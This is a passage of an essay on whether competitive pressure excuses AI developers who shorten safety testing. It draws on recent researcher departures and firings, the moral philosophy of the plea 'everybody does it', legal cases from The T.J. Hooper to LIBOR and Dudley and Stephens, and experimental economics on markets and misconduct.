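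Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. He still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. So he gave up money because of where he thought the race was heading, not because anyone had threatened to fire him unless he did something wrong.

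Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says it dismissed them for a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI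 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details.

The researchers gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They believe they stayed within their jobs and the company's norms, and they deny leaking a story about its models to the press. Each also described a particular dispute:

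- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
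- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor, and says he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under either account, OpenAI did not dismiss anyone for refusing an order to weaken a safeguard, so the case is not direct evidence of what happens to people who refuse. It may still affect what other employees reasonably fear. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. An engineer who had read about this might expect harsher consequences for refusing than she would have expected in August. Her excuse for complying would then be a little better even if OpenAI's account is correct,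 because the excuse depends on what she could reasonably believe. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a joint statement on pacing AI development, which suggests that many of them felt able to speak.

Coxon and Benton show that some researchers can leave. One gave up some shares but kept others, and the second had a new job in the same field. People who can afford to leave are probably more likely to do so, and to do it publicly. These two cases count against Pelham's senior researcher, who was at least as free to go, but we can learn very little from them about an engineer on a visa with two months' savings.

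### Leaving or staying

In his open letter, also dated 8 October, Bengio asked researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that he was not judging those who stay and that they have real reasons to, especially access to information and resources the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, as an alternative. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

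Bengio was recruiting as well as arguing, but his offer means that anyone LawZero would hire can no longer claim to have nowhere else to go. That probably applies more to the senior researcher than to the engineer, who would need a new employer able to sponsor her visa within sixty days.

The main reply to Bengio is that staying may do more good. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed even though he publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc also quotes his view that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and did not tell them to leave. The three counted the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. An outside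 investigator like METR needs people inside the company who will explain what happened.

This reply offers a justification for keeping the job, and it resembles the marginal-risk argument applied to one person. Its strength depends on the person's work. Someone who finds flaws that a replacement would miss has a good case for staying, but a pretraining researcher has a weaker one because his work makes the models more capable.

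A good reason to stay at a company does not justify everything an employee does there. Pelham's senior researcher may have been right to keep his job and still wrong to sign the certificate. He could reply that if he had refused, he would have lost his position and the chance to do good in it. That may be true, but if he signs whenever refusing would be risky, the influence he is protecting does little good. He should be able to name a release he has delayed or a flaw he has made Pelham fix.

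Chief executives can make the same reply about themselves. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. An executive who does this cannot claim to be unaware of the danger.

Coxon described his colleagues as almost resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Pelham's engineer believes the race will go on whatever she does, which is close to the truth for her but much less true for the person who sets the release dates. The antitrust risk of a joint agreement, which Benton also mentions, is a real obstacle for a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down, but Pelham's chief executive did not need any other company's agreement to wait five weeks.

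## The plea that everybody does it

Pelham's chief executive could still say that nobody else would have waited. Suppose this is nearly true, because three of Pelham's four rivals now test new models for about three weeks and the fourth still takes eight. A manager in this position may well say "everybody does it", which could mean any of four things.

| What the speaker means | What would have to be true | Kind of plea |
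|---|---|---|
| The practice is acceptable | Three weeks of testing is enough | Justification |
| Refusing changes nothing | The public would be in as much danger if Pelham finished its test | Justification |
| Refusing is ruinous | Pelham would suffer a loss that nobody could fairly expect it to accept | Excuse or mitigation, unless the loss outweighs the harm to others |
| I did not know it was wrong | The practice misled the speaker, who had no good reason to doubt it | Excuse |

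People often move from one meaning of "everybody does it" to another without noticing. A manager may first defend a three-week test as normal in the industry. If someone then mentions hospitals, he may reply that Pelham would have lost its biggest customer by testing for longer, but by then he is asking for sympathy and no longer defending the length of the test.

A company that says refusing to weaken its safety measures would change nothing is making something close to the marginal-risk argument. If it says refusing would ruin it, that is a plea of insecurity, and the number of other companies weakening theirs matters only if it makes the loss worse.

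Holley (1997), in *Everyone's Doing It*, considers how common practice bears on moral judgment. It plainly matters in some cases. A house seller who asks for more than she expects to get deceives nobody, because buyers know how asking prices work. Kavka's Italian companies understated their profits to officials who treated the figure as an opening bid. In both cases, common practice changes what other people understand by the act, and so what the act does to them. But a company's three-week safety test finds no more flaws when three other companies also test for three weeks.

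### Green's five conditions

Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, tried to work out when the plea succeeds. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), he proposed five conditions for deciding when the prevalence of some undesirable behaviour justifies joining in:

1. Refraining will unavoidably cause significant harm to oneself or to people one cares about.
2. Joining in will not itself do equal or greater harm to others.
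3. Joining in will not lead others to do the same in ways that are equally or more harmful.
4. Refraining will not lead others to refrain.
5. Refraining will unavoidably result in others doing the same thing, or something else, that is more harmful than one's own conduct would be.

Green calls these conditions prima facie, so other considerations can defeat them. In a note on "unavoidably", he counts the hardship of refusing as unavoidable if every way of escaping it would bring on something worse, such as going out of business. He also thinks the harm to oneself can sometimes turn a permission into a duty, because a manager may be responsible for other people in the firm who would suffer if he refused.

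Green criticises the philosophers Kurt Baier and Jonathan Glover for giving too little attention to what would happen if everyone knew about the conduct and treated it as a public rule. So a company can't meet the conditions about influence just by keeping its conduct quiet.

In one of his business cases, a firm faces demands for payments in a foreign country. He concludes that it should refuse, and adds that refusing may protect it from further extortion and from damage to its policies and standing at home. The conditions about influence help explain this verdict, because each firm that pays gives officials another reason to demand money from the next one, and each refusal makes it a little easier for other firms to refuse.

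The last condition covers people who join in a wrong to stop worse people from taking charge of it. Green thinks of it as the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe. Their members often argued that they had to take part in German crimes because the Germans would otherwise take control and cause more suffering. Green accepts the logic of this argument but notes that it usually proved factually wrong. The councils acted under a terror that no company faces, and they had every reason to want to judge correctly. A developer that says it must release its model because someone else's would be worse should expect to misjudge this too, especially since it profits from that conclusion.

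This condition is not sufficient by itself either. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a murderer is about to kill twenty people but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor kills the other one. Green replies that we also have to consider that giving in would encourage the use of other people as agents of violence.

The five conditions concern justification, but Green also leaves room for excuses in his first note. He has in mind cases where people still think an act was wrong but withhold the blame that the person who did it deserves, for instance because he was ignorant or incapable. (Withholding deserved blame sounds more like mercy than an excuse.) So a developer that fails the five conditions did wrong but may still have an excuse.

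### De George's reply and Green's answer

In *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), the business ethicist Richard De George is sceptical of the plea, observing that people do not usually accept it as a justification for something otherwise immoral. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes abroad. He adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there, but did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

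These examples count against the claim that a practice is acceptable because it is common. They count less against the five conditions, in which commonness matters mainly because it can mean that refusing would hurt whoever refuses or achieve nothing. If a child could show that telling the truth would get her badly hurt and help nobody, her parents might accept her lie, but they would do so because of the danger, not because other children lie too.

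Green's *Everyone's Doing It* (1991) replies to De George. It refers to an accounting case about Fotomat, a chain of film-developing kiosks, and to Green's reading of Kant's categorical imperative as a "legislative" metaphor. On a reading like this, someone deciding whether to join in a practice has to choose as if she were making a law for everybody. This fits Green's emphasis on public rules. It also makes the plea that everybody does it harder to use, because a legislator can't take everyone else's conduct as given.

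### Pelham and the five conditions

Pelham does not meet most of these conditions if the missing weeks of tests concerned attacks on hospital networks. It had cash for two years and several ways to keep its customers, so it could have avoided significant harm from a five-week delay. The danger to patients was also greater than the loss Pelham avoided.

Pelham's influence on its rivals also weakens its excuse. The fourth rival, which still tests for eight weeks, will now face four competitors that don't. The others might not have followed if Pelham had finished its test, but Pelham cannot assume that none would have, because other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published one. To show that waiting would have led to something worse, Pelham would need evidence that its customers would have switched to a model more dangerous than its own undertested one, but it knew only that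 a rival had tested lightly.

Tarn, the start-up with five weeks' cash, has a stronger case. Refusing might have put it out of business, and few companies copy a firm of twelve people. But it still fails the condition about harm to others. Either company could meet that condition if the missing tests were only for tasteless jokes.

### Tugboats without radios

American courts faced a similar plea after two coal barges sank off New Jersey in March 1928. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) describes how two tugs towing them north in fair weather passed the Delaware Breakwater, a place of shelter, around midnight on 8 March. Four other tows had taken shelter there, partly because of weather reports. The tugs' masters missed that evening's radio forecast of stronger winds because the only receivers on board, which they owned personally, did not work. A gale caught the tugs the next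 day.

The owner of the tugs had not supplied radios, and only one company on that coast did. Hand considered whether the rarity of radios fully answered the charge that the tugs were unfit for the voyage. He conceded that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he wrote that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that it "never may set its own tests". Courts have to decide what is required, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the tugs liable.

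Hand used the word "excuse", but the plea he rejected was closer to a justification. The tug owner wanted the court to treat the trade's practice as the standard of care. He did not ask for sympathy on the ground that rivals had forced him to save money on radios.

The sentence about universal disregard also went further than the case required, because Hand found no custom at all. Some tugs had radios and others did not, and he thought it enough to say that the careful owners were right "and the others too slack". *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a better example of a whole profession falling short. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the Washington Supreme Court held doctors negligent for following this practice. The decision was unusual, since American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors than to other trades. Many later courts have held,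 more mildly, that custom is some evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle it.

Pelham's fourth rival resembles the one company that supplied radios. Its example does not prove that eight weeks is necessary. If it did, a developer could impose a useless test on the whole industry by adopting it first. Hand also relied on the facts that a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that tugs had no other way to learn of some dangers. Pelham can fairly object that five weeks of delay costs far more than a radio. It would then be arguing about the cost and value of the tests, as it should, and the practices of its other three rivals would only be evidence on that question.

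Competitors' shorter tests would be rather weak evidence that longer ones are unnecessary. If three developers had each studied the matter and concluded that the later weeks of testing found nothing, we would learn something about the tests. But if one cut its tests to save time and the other two followed because they were afraid of losing customers, we learn nothing about whether the later weeks were needed.

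### What market practice showed about Tom Hayes

Common practice played a different role in the prosecutions over LIBOR, an interest rate set each day from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Contracts worth well over $300 trillion depended on it. Tom Hayes, who traded in Tokyo for UBS and later Citigroup, asked colleagues, brokers and people at other banks to help move the yen rate in the direction that suited his trades. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in 2015, and he received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four years in 2019 over the euro equivalent, EURIBOR.

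In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes* and *R v Palombo* because the juries had been misdirected, not because other traders had behaved in the same way. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that if a bank took any account of its trading advantage, the rate it submitted could not, as a matter of law, be a genuine or honest estimate. But whether an estimate was genuine depended on what the submitter believed, and only the jury could decide that. Hayes had said he wanted submitters to choose the most helpful figure from a range they already considered accurate. The court added that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

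The Supreme Court did not relax its view of what banks were allowed to do. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, compared a bank to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves somewhere between 75 and 80. If parents have promised the teacher money for a high mark, he may not give 80 for that reason, even though it is within the range. Likewise, a bank could not let its profits influence which rate it submitted.

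The judge's directions on dishonesty, which Leggatt reprints in an annex, covered market practice. The jury had to decide whether ordinary honest people would consider Hayes's conduct dishonest. On this question, the judge told jurors to ignore the standards of the market, "even if many or even all regarded it as acceptable". The jury also had to decide whether Hayes must have realised that ordinary people would see it that way. Hayes said he had watched other banks do the same, thought the practice was common and widely accepted, and had his employers' encouragement. The judge let the jury decide whether any of this was true and whether it helped. In the Supreme Court, nobody suggested that these directions were materially wrong.

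After *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), English courts stopped asking whether the defendant realised that his conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards. Jurors must still establish what he actually knew or believed about the facts before they judge his honesty, so common practice in a market can still be relevant.

In Palombo's case, people who had helped create EURIBOR said in statements that they had expected banks to consider their commercial interests when several rates were equally accurate. The judge refused to use these statements to interpret the EURIBOR code. But two of the witnesses testified before the jury, because both sides agreed that their evidence was relevant to whether the defendants had been dishonest. The evidence could therefore help show what a trader might innocently have believed, although it could not change what the code required.

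Suppose the speed limit on a road is 40, a tree hides the sign, and everybody drives at 50. Their speed is good evidence that a visitor who also drove at 50 thought the limit was 50. But the limit is still 40, and everybody else's speed doesn't excuse a driver who knows the limit because they pass the sign every morning or put it up.

At Pelham, a tester who had just arrived from a company with three-week tests might think three weeks was enough. She would have a decent excuse until somebody showed her the plan. The managers can't say the same, because they had approved an eight-week test and knew which parts they were dropping. They might say they knew the facts but did not see that skipping the tests was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance ever excuses. Even those who think it does would want to know why the managers had set aside eight weeks.

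### An excuse that comes before the act

So far the plea has been something people say when they are accused, but they can also say it to themselves beforehand. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza suggested that this helps to explain juvenile delinquency. They noticed that many young offenders felt guilty and admired law-abiding people, which would be odd if they had simply rejected ordinary morality. Sykes and Matza thought that these offenders accepted the rules but had learned ways to make exceptions for themselves. They called these "techniques of neutralisation" and described five:

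- denying responsibility ("I couldn't help it");
- denying that anyone was hurt;
- denying that there was a real victim, since the person deserved it;
- condemning the people who condemn them;
- appealing to a higher loyalty, such as loyalty to friends.

These resemble defences that the law accepts, but offenders stretch them further than the law does. Sykes and Matza's most important claim was that such excuses also come before the offence and make it possible, because they remove the guilt that would otherwise have stopped the offender. People usually think of them as coming afterwards, to protect him from blame.

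Joseph Heath applied this idea to business crime in 2008. Most executives who break the law have ordinary moral views and are not poor, so neither bad values nor poverty explains much of their crime. Heath thought their working lives supply them with plausible rationalisations. He added two rationalisations to the original five: that they are entitled to the benefit, and that everyone else is doing it. If he is right, a course in moral theory will do little for managers who already agree that fraud is wrong, and they need to learn to recognise the excuse while they are still deciding.

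The theory is hard to test because researchers usually interview offenders after the offence, when it is difficult to tell whether the excuse came first. Experiments can control the timing, and some have examined the related excuse that someone else would have done the harm anyway. Still, the theory fits what commonly happens in meetings. Suppose that on the Friday of the third week, one of Pelham's managers is uneasy about the hospital tests, and she stops objecting when a colleague tells her that nobody runs them any more. The plea has then helped to cause the wrong, so Pelham cannot later present it as only an explanation.

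She may have sincerely believed the claim, which would make her less cynical than a manager who knew it was false. But the belief came at a convenient moment, and she did not check it. If she had called the fourth rival or read its published test reports, she would have learned that it still ran the tests. We would judge a junior employee more gently if he had asked in good faith what other companies did and received the same wrong answer.

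### When "everybody" is five companies

The plea that everybody does it is strongest when the practice affects only the people who take part in it. Poker players may bluff one another because they all know the game and chose to play. The plea is much weaker when the practice endangers outsiders. LIBOR rigging also affected ordinary borrowers, who did not know what traders said to one another and could not have protected themselves if they had. Hospital patients are in a similar position, except that they could lose their lives, and they would not have accepted three-week tests even if every developer had.

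A company also has a weaker plea if it helped to make the practice common. Suppose Pelham had been the first of the five to cut its tests. A year later it could truthfully say that nearly everyone tests for three weeks, but that would be partly its own doing, and so a case of prior fault. In fact three rivals cut their tests before Pelham did, so it can cite their example, but not that of a developer that cuts its tests next month because Pelham has just done so. Pelham also shouldn't tell journalists that the whole industry tests this way, because the fourth rival's managers will read that and may cut their tests too.

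The small number of frontier developers makes the plea weaker still. In a city with 5,000 restaurants, one owner who declares every cash payment raises the proportion of honest restaurants by 0.02 percentage points, and probably nobody notices. If Pelham finishes its test, the proportion of developers that test fully rises from one in five to two in five, and the other four will hear about it within days. Green's conditions about influence are therefore easy for the restaurant owner to meet and very hard for Pelham.

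A claim about five companies is also easy to check. Anyone told that everybody does it can ask which companies do, and in this case one of the five does not. Developers keep much of their testing secret, so Pelham may be honestly mistaken about a rival. It should then say that it doesn't know what the others do, which is a much less persuasive defence.

The plea that refusing would ruin the company can be more believable in a small industry. Pelham has only four rivals, so a single competitor that releases early can take a large share of its customers, whereas one dishonest restaurant among 5,000 hardly affects the others. A frontier developer may therefore have a real case, even though it can rarely say that refusing would change nothing. It would have to prove the threat of ruin from its own accounts, and Pelham's show enough cash for two years.

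## What studies show about competition and misconduct

A company that can't show it was close to ruin may argue more generally that competition makes good conduct so hard that we can't expect much of anyone who faces it. Economists have tested parts of this claim in online experiments, laboratory markets and a study of New York garages. Competition makes some kinds of misconduct more common, but the average effect is small and varies widely with the setting.

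### Forty-five experiments on one question

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams around the world to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each team designed its own online experiment, in which one group of participants competed and another did not. The organisers chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these experiments, about 400 to each.

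In one experiment, researchers measured how much people exaggerated the number of puzzles they had solved in five minutes. Everyone received 10p for each correct answer they reported, and those in the competing group received another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In a second experiment, people in the competing group raced to position sliders on a screen for a £10 prize. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

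Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. When the organisers analysed every experiment the same way, the effect was 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

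The results also differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten, and in about one in four it worsens behaviour by more than the usual threshold for a small effect. A team that ran only one experiment could easily have concluded that competition worsens behaviour or that it improves it, depending on the design.

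In 19 of the 45 designs, including the one with the sliders, behaving badly could not help anyone win. Those experiments tested whether competing makes people less generous or honest in general, rather than the pressure developers cite, which is having to cut corners to stay in the race. In the other 26 designs, how people behaved did affect their chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, though 45 designs are too few to rule one out.

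The average measures only how much competition changes behaviour, so its small size doesn't show that most people resist competitive pressure. If 40% of people cheat without competition and 43% cheat with it, the effect is small even though many people cheat. Competition would be a poor excuse for most of the cheats in the competing group, because they would probably have cheated anyway. The Krupp judges rejected a plea of necessity for a similar reason.

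### Garages in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each facility, adjusting for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage.

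The average pass rate was 93%. Each additional nearby rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points, or about nine more passes per 10,000 tests. Bennett and colleagues calculate that at least 39,000 of the passes over the four years would have been failures if no facility had a rival that close. Because the worst cars cause so much of the pollution, the researchers think these passes may have added as much pollution as another million average cars on the road.

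The effect was much larger for some tests than for others.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 points |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose results were easier to fake | +0.254 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Tests at established facilities | +0.073 points |
| Tests at facilities in their first year | +0.293 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | No clear change |

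These differences make cheating a more likely explanation than a harmless feature of busy districts. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Bennett and colleagues still warn that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

The difference between older and newer cars weakens the excuse. Garages had the same rivals whichever car they tested, but extra rivals barely changed the results for cars that were harder to pass dishonestly. Competition seems to have led garages to cheat when it was easy, but it didn't make honest testing impossible.

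A garage's loss from honestly failing one car was also modest. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Bennett and colleagues put the yearly service and repair bill for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee at just over $2,200, about half of which would be gross profit. Failing one would therefore cost a garage at most about $120 a year in gross profit on average, assuming the owner would otherwise have had all the work done there.

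New garages had more reason to fear going out of business. Of those that opened during the study, 40% closed within a year and another 34% closed the following year. They responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established garages did, which is some evidence that a fragile business finds it harder to behave well. This supports Tarn's excuse more than Pelham's, since Tarn is the start-up with five weeks' cash. But someone who opens a garage beside five others can foresee the pressure, so she may be partly to blame for being under it, which would weaken her excuse.

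### When more competition means less misconduct

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) offers a theoretical model, with no data of its own, of why the effect varies so much. The model assumes that a firm deciding how far to misbehave weighs the extra profit, the discomfort of doing wrong, and the expected penalty, which depends on how much profit the firm has to lose if caught.

If a new competitor enters a market and every firm keeps its prices the same, each firm has fewer customers. It would then gain less by cheating them, feel less guilty because it would harm fewer people, and have less to lose. These changes cancel out, so firms cheat as much as before. Whether they end up cheating more or less depends on how they change their prices.

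In a mass market, where customers see the products as nearly interchangeable, firms cut prices to win customers back. They then earn less on each sale, so they have even less to lose and misconduct rises. In a niche market, each firm raises prices for the loyal customers it has left. It then earns more on each sale and has more to lose, so misconduct falls.

This assumes that people reason calmly about the wrong. If it provokes instinctive revulsion, Thanassoulis adds a fixed amount of distress for doing it at all. Markets with many small firms then stay free of misconduct, because no firm earns enough from cheating to make up for that distress. Markets with a few firms can end up with either no misconduct or widespread misconduct.

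Frontier AI has only a few firms, but it is less clear which kind of misconduct shortening a safety test would be. Thanassoulis notes that people tend to react emotionally when the link between their act and the harm is immediate or physical. Pelham's managers cut five weeks from a schedule, and any victims would be strangers in a hospital months later, so the managers probably reasoned about it calmly. If so, Thanassoulis's model predicts that more competition would make such cuts more common where customers treat AI models as interchangeable, and less common where each developer has loyal customers who will pay more.

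The model predicts that a firm will cheat more when it has less to lose by being caught. This is a reason to expect misconduct, but it does not excuse the firm or give much reason to sympathise with it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. About 46% accepted when deciding alone, but about 76% did when trading in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result but concluded from further tests that repetition, rather than the market, had eroded people's morals. If they are right, a developer that makes the same difficult decision at every release should worry about the effects of repetition as well as pressure from rivals.

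In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman accounted for repetition and still found that markets made people behave somewhat worse. They also tested whether people trade more readily when someone else would trade in their place. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth more to the traders than the donation, but the last few gave a buyer and seller only 20 cents to share.

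The three main versions, with 100 participants each, differed in how much one person could trade.

| Limit on each trader | Could one person's refusal reduce the total harm? | Tried to make trades with tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Yes | 16% |
| Three units | Yes | 32% |
| The whole market's 15 units | No, if others were willing to trade | 83% |

When the researchers filled a market with people of similar, middling concern for the charity, it did just as much harm, so the few most selfish traders did not cause the jump to 83%. In a further experiment, the researchers told some traders that many people had been active at the same point in an earlier session, and those traders became more active. The belief that others will do the harm anyway can therefore be self-fulfilling.

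Pelham is closer to the traders with a limit of three units than to those in the last row, because withholding an undertested model removes the danger that model would have added. Most of the traders with that limit refused the worst trades. Pelham does resemble the traders in the last row in that its customers can go to a rival.

The 83% is weaker evidence for mitigation than it may seem, because refusing would have cost those traders only a few cents. They were under hardly any pressure and had a persuasive excuse for themselves, much like Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralisation.

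A clear social norm may weaken the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested this "replacement excuse" in a series of experiments, published as *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act. Where there was no norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so instead. The published version is more cautious, describing the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

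The vaccine markets are a reason for that caution. Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation for money. Most disapproved, and those in the market with 83% disapproved about as much as those in the others, so they broke a norm they recognized. Most AI developers can't claim the norm was unclear, because they already have written safety policies, but a policy may not be enough to prevent misconduct if everyone expects to be replaced.

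Danzer and Holzmann (2025) wanted to explain this disagreement in *Excuse My Behavior*. They surveyed 2,369 people in Germany, who chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences, either a payment to the participant or a donation to a climate charity. One group read that the flight from Munich to Paris would take off anyway and that someone else might take the seat. They chose the flight over the train 5.5 percentage points more often than a control group that read nothing. The effect on choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one was similar but less certain, and there was no clear effect on choosing apples from New Zealand.

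An excuse about waste had a larger effect. People who read one sentence saying that the seat might stay empty, or that the apples might be thrown away, made the selfish choice 8 to 12 percentage points more often. This could matter for developers, because by the time they test a model they have already paid to train it, and leaving it unused may feel like a waste. The results are preliminary, though, and buying a T-shirt is very different from releasing a dangerous product.

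In a more recent market experiment, Holzmann (2026) compared a single consumer with two who shared a market, so that either could buy what the other gave up. Total emissions were higher with two consumers. Participants then voted on a carbon price, and those who had shared a market were five points less likely to support it if the revenue went into the general state budget. Sharing a market made no such difference under the other two ways of spending the revenue.

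### How observers judge people under pressure

These experiments mostly measure what people do, not whether observers blame them less for it. Judging an act inappropriate also isn't the same as blaming the person who did it. The traders in the vaccine markets told the researchers that cancelling donations was wrong, but not how much blame someone deserved for doing it when nine others were ready to.

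What people do can also differ from what they approve of. In Danzer and Holzmann's survey, the replacement excuse made people choose the flight more often without making flying clearly more acceptable to them. It made people rate imported apples as more acceptable, but they did not clearly choose them more often. So a developer can't treat the spread of a practice as evidence that people approve of it.

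The psychologist Robert Woolfolk and his colleagues studied blame more directly in 2006. Their participants read about a man who learns that his friend is having an affair with his wife. Hijackers then order him to shoot the friend. Participants held the man more responsible if he wanted to shoot his friend, even when he had no other option. If people judge companies the same way, they will blame Pelham more when its managers had been hoping for an excuse to release early, whatever the rival did.

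Observers may also blame the wrong person. In an experiment that Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published in 2012, one player could divide some money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. If the second player chose the unfair division, those who lost out mainly punished him and largely spared the player who had passed the choice on. An engineer who signs a certificate on her boss's orders could likewise take most of the blame. Neither experiment involved market competition, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would judge a developer.

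### From 70p to billions

These laboratory results are hard to apply to a company that could lose billions, because both the rewards and the possible harm in the experiments were tiny. People who stay honest when 70p is at stake might not do so for a fortune. But someone who exaggerates a puzzle score for 70p may be horrified at endangering a hospital for any sum. Raising both the reward and the harm could make people behave better or worse, and we can't learn which from experiments with small stakes.

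The experiments also offered people bonuses, whereas the excuse of competitive pressure depends on a threatened loss. Researchers can't ethically threaten someone's home or business, so they mostly study temptation. The New York garages are more informative here because some of them were in danger of closing.

A company's loss of a billion dollars also does not fall on one person in the way that losing 70p does. But Pelham's chief executive answers to a board and hundreds of employees, which could add pressure that an anonymous online game leaves out. Still, he had colleagues to consult and a written test plan, so he was better placed to decide well than someone with five minutes to work on a puzzle. The law would expect a person of reasonable firmness to use those advantages.

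The most relevant evidence would come from AI developers. Researchers could compare how long each developer tested its models before and after a rival announced a release, much as Bennett and colleagues compared garages with more and fewer neighbours. There are so few frontier developers that researchers would have little data. They would also need to know how much cash each company had. For instance, the fourth rival's full eight-week test counts against Pelham's excuse unless that rival could afford the delay much more easily.

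## Reducing blame without lowering the standard

If researchers did see the accounts and found that the fourth rival could afford a five-week delay much more easily than Pelham could, Pelham would deserve a little less blame for cutting its test. But an attacker could use Pelham's model against a hospital just as easily, so patients would be in the same danger. The safety standard concerns that danger, so it would stay the same however much blame Pelham deserved.

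English judges kept the two separate in a much grimmer case. In 1884 Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens and a third man were adrift in an open boat with a sick cabin boy after their yacht sank. Dudley and Stephens killed the boy, and the three men ate his body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that they would probably have died otherwise. In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge called the killing wilful murder. He admitted that judges often have to set "standards we cannot reach ourselves", but he refused to let compassion change the definition of the crime and left mercy to the Crown. According to a student summary, *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the court sentenced both men to death, the Crown pardoned them, and they served six months.

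Lord Coleridge also asked who was to judge this sort of necessity. Allowing the defence would let the people who gained from the killing decide that it was necessary. The men had picked the weakest person in the boat. Pelham's managers likewise decided for themselves that they had to release, with no patient at the meeting.

### Why the standard should stay at eight weeks

In *What Is an Excuse?*, the philosopher Erin Kelly (2018) gives a general argument for judging the act and the person separately. She holds that an act is wrong if nobody could justify that type of behaviour to the people it harms, and that what someone ought to have done depends on what a morally motivated person would do. If this was too hard for a particular person, they may deserve compassion, but Kelly finds it "morally suspect" to conclude that they did not wrong their victim.

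One of Kelly's examples is a prisoner who brutalises another inmate to avoid looking weak. We may blame him less because we can guess what happens to prisoners who look weak. But the other inmate is just as badly hurt, and had as much right as anyone to be left alone. Pelham was afraid of falling behind other companies, and it similarly endangered patients who had done nothing to it.

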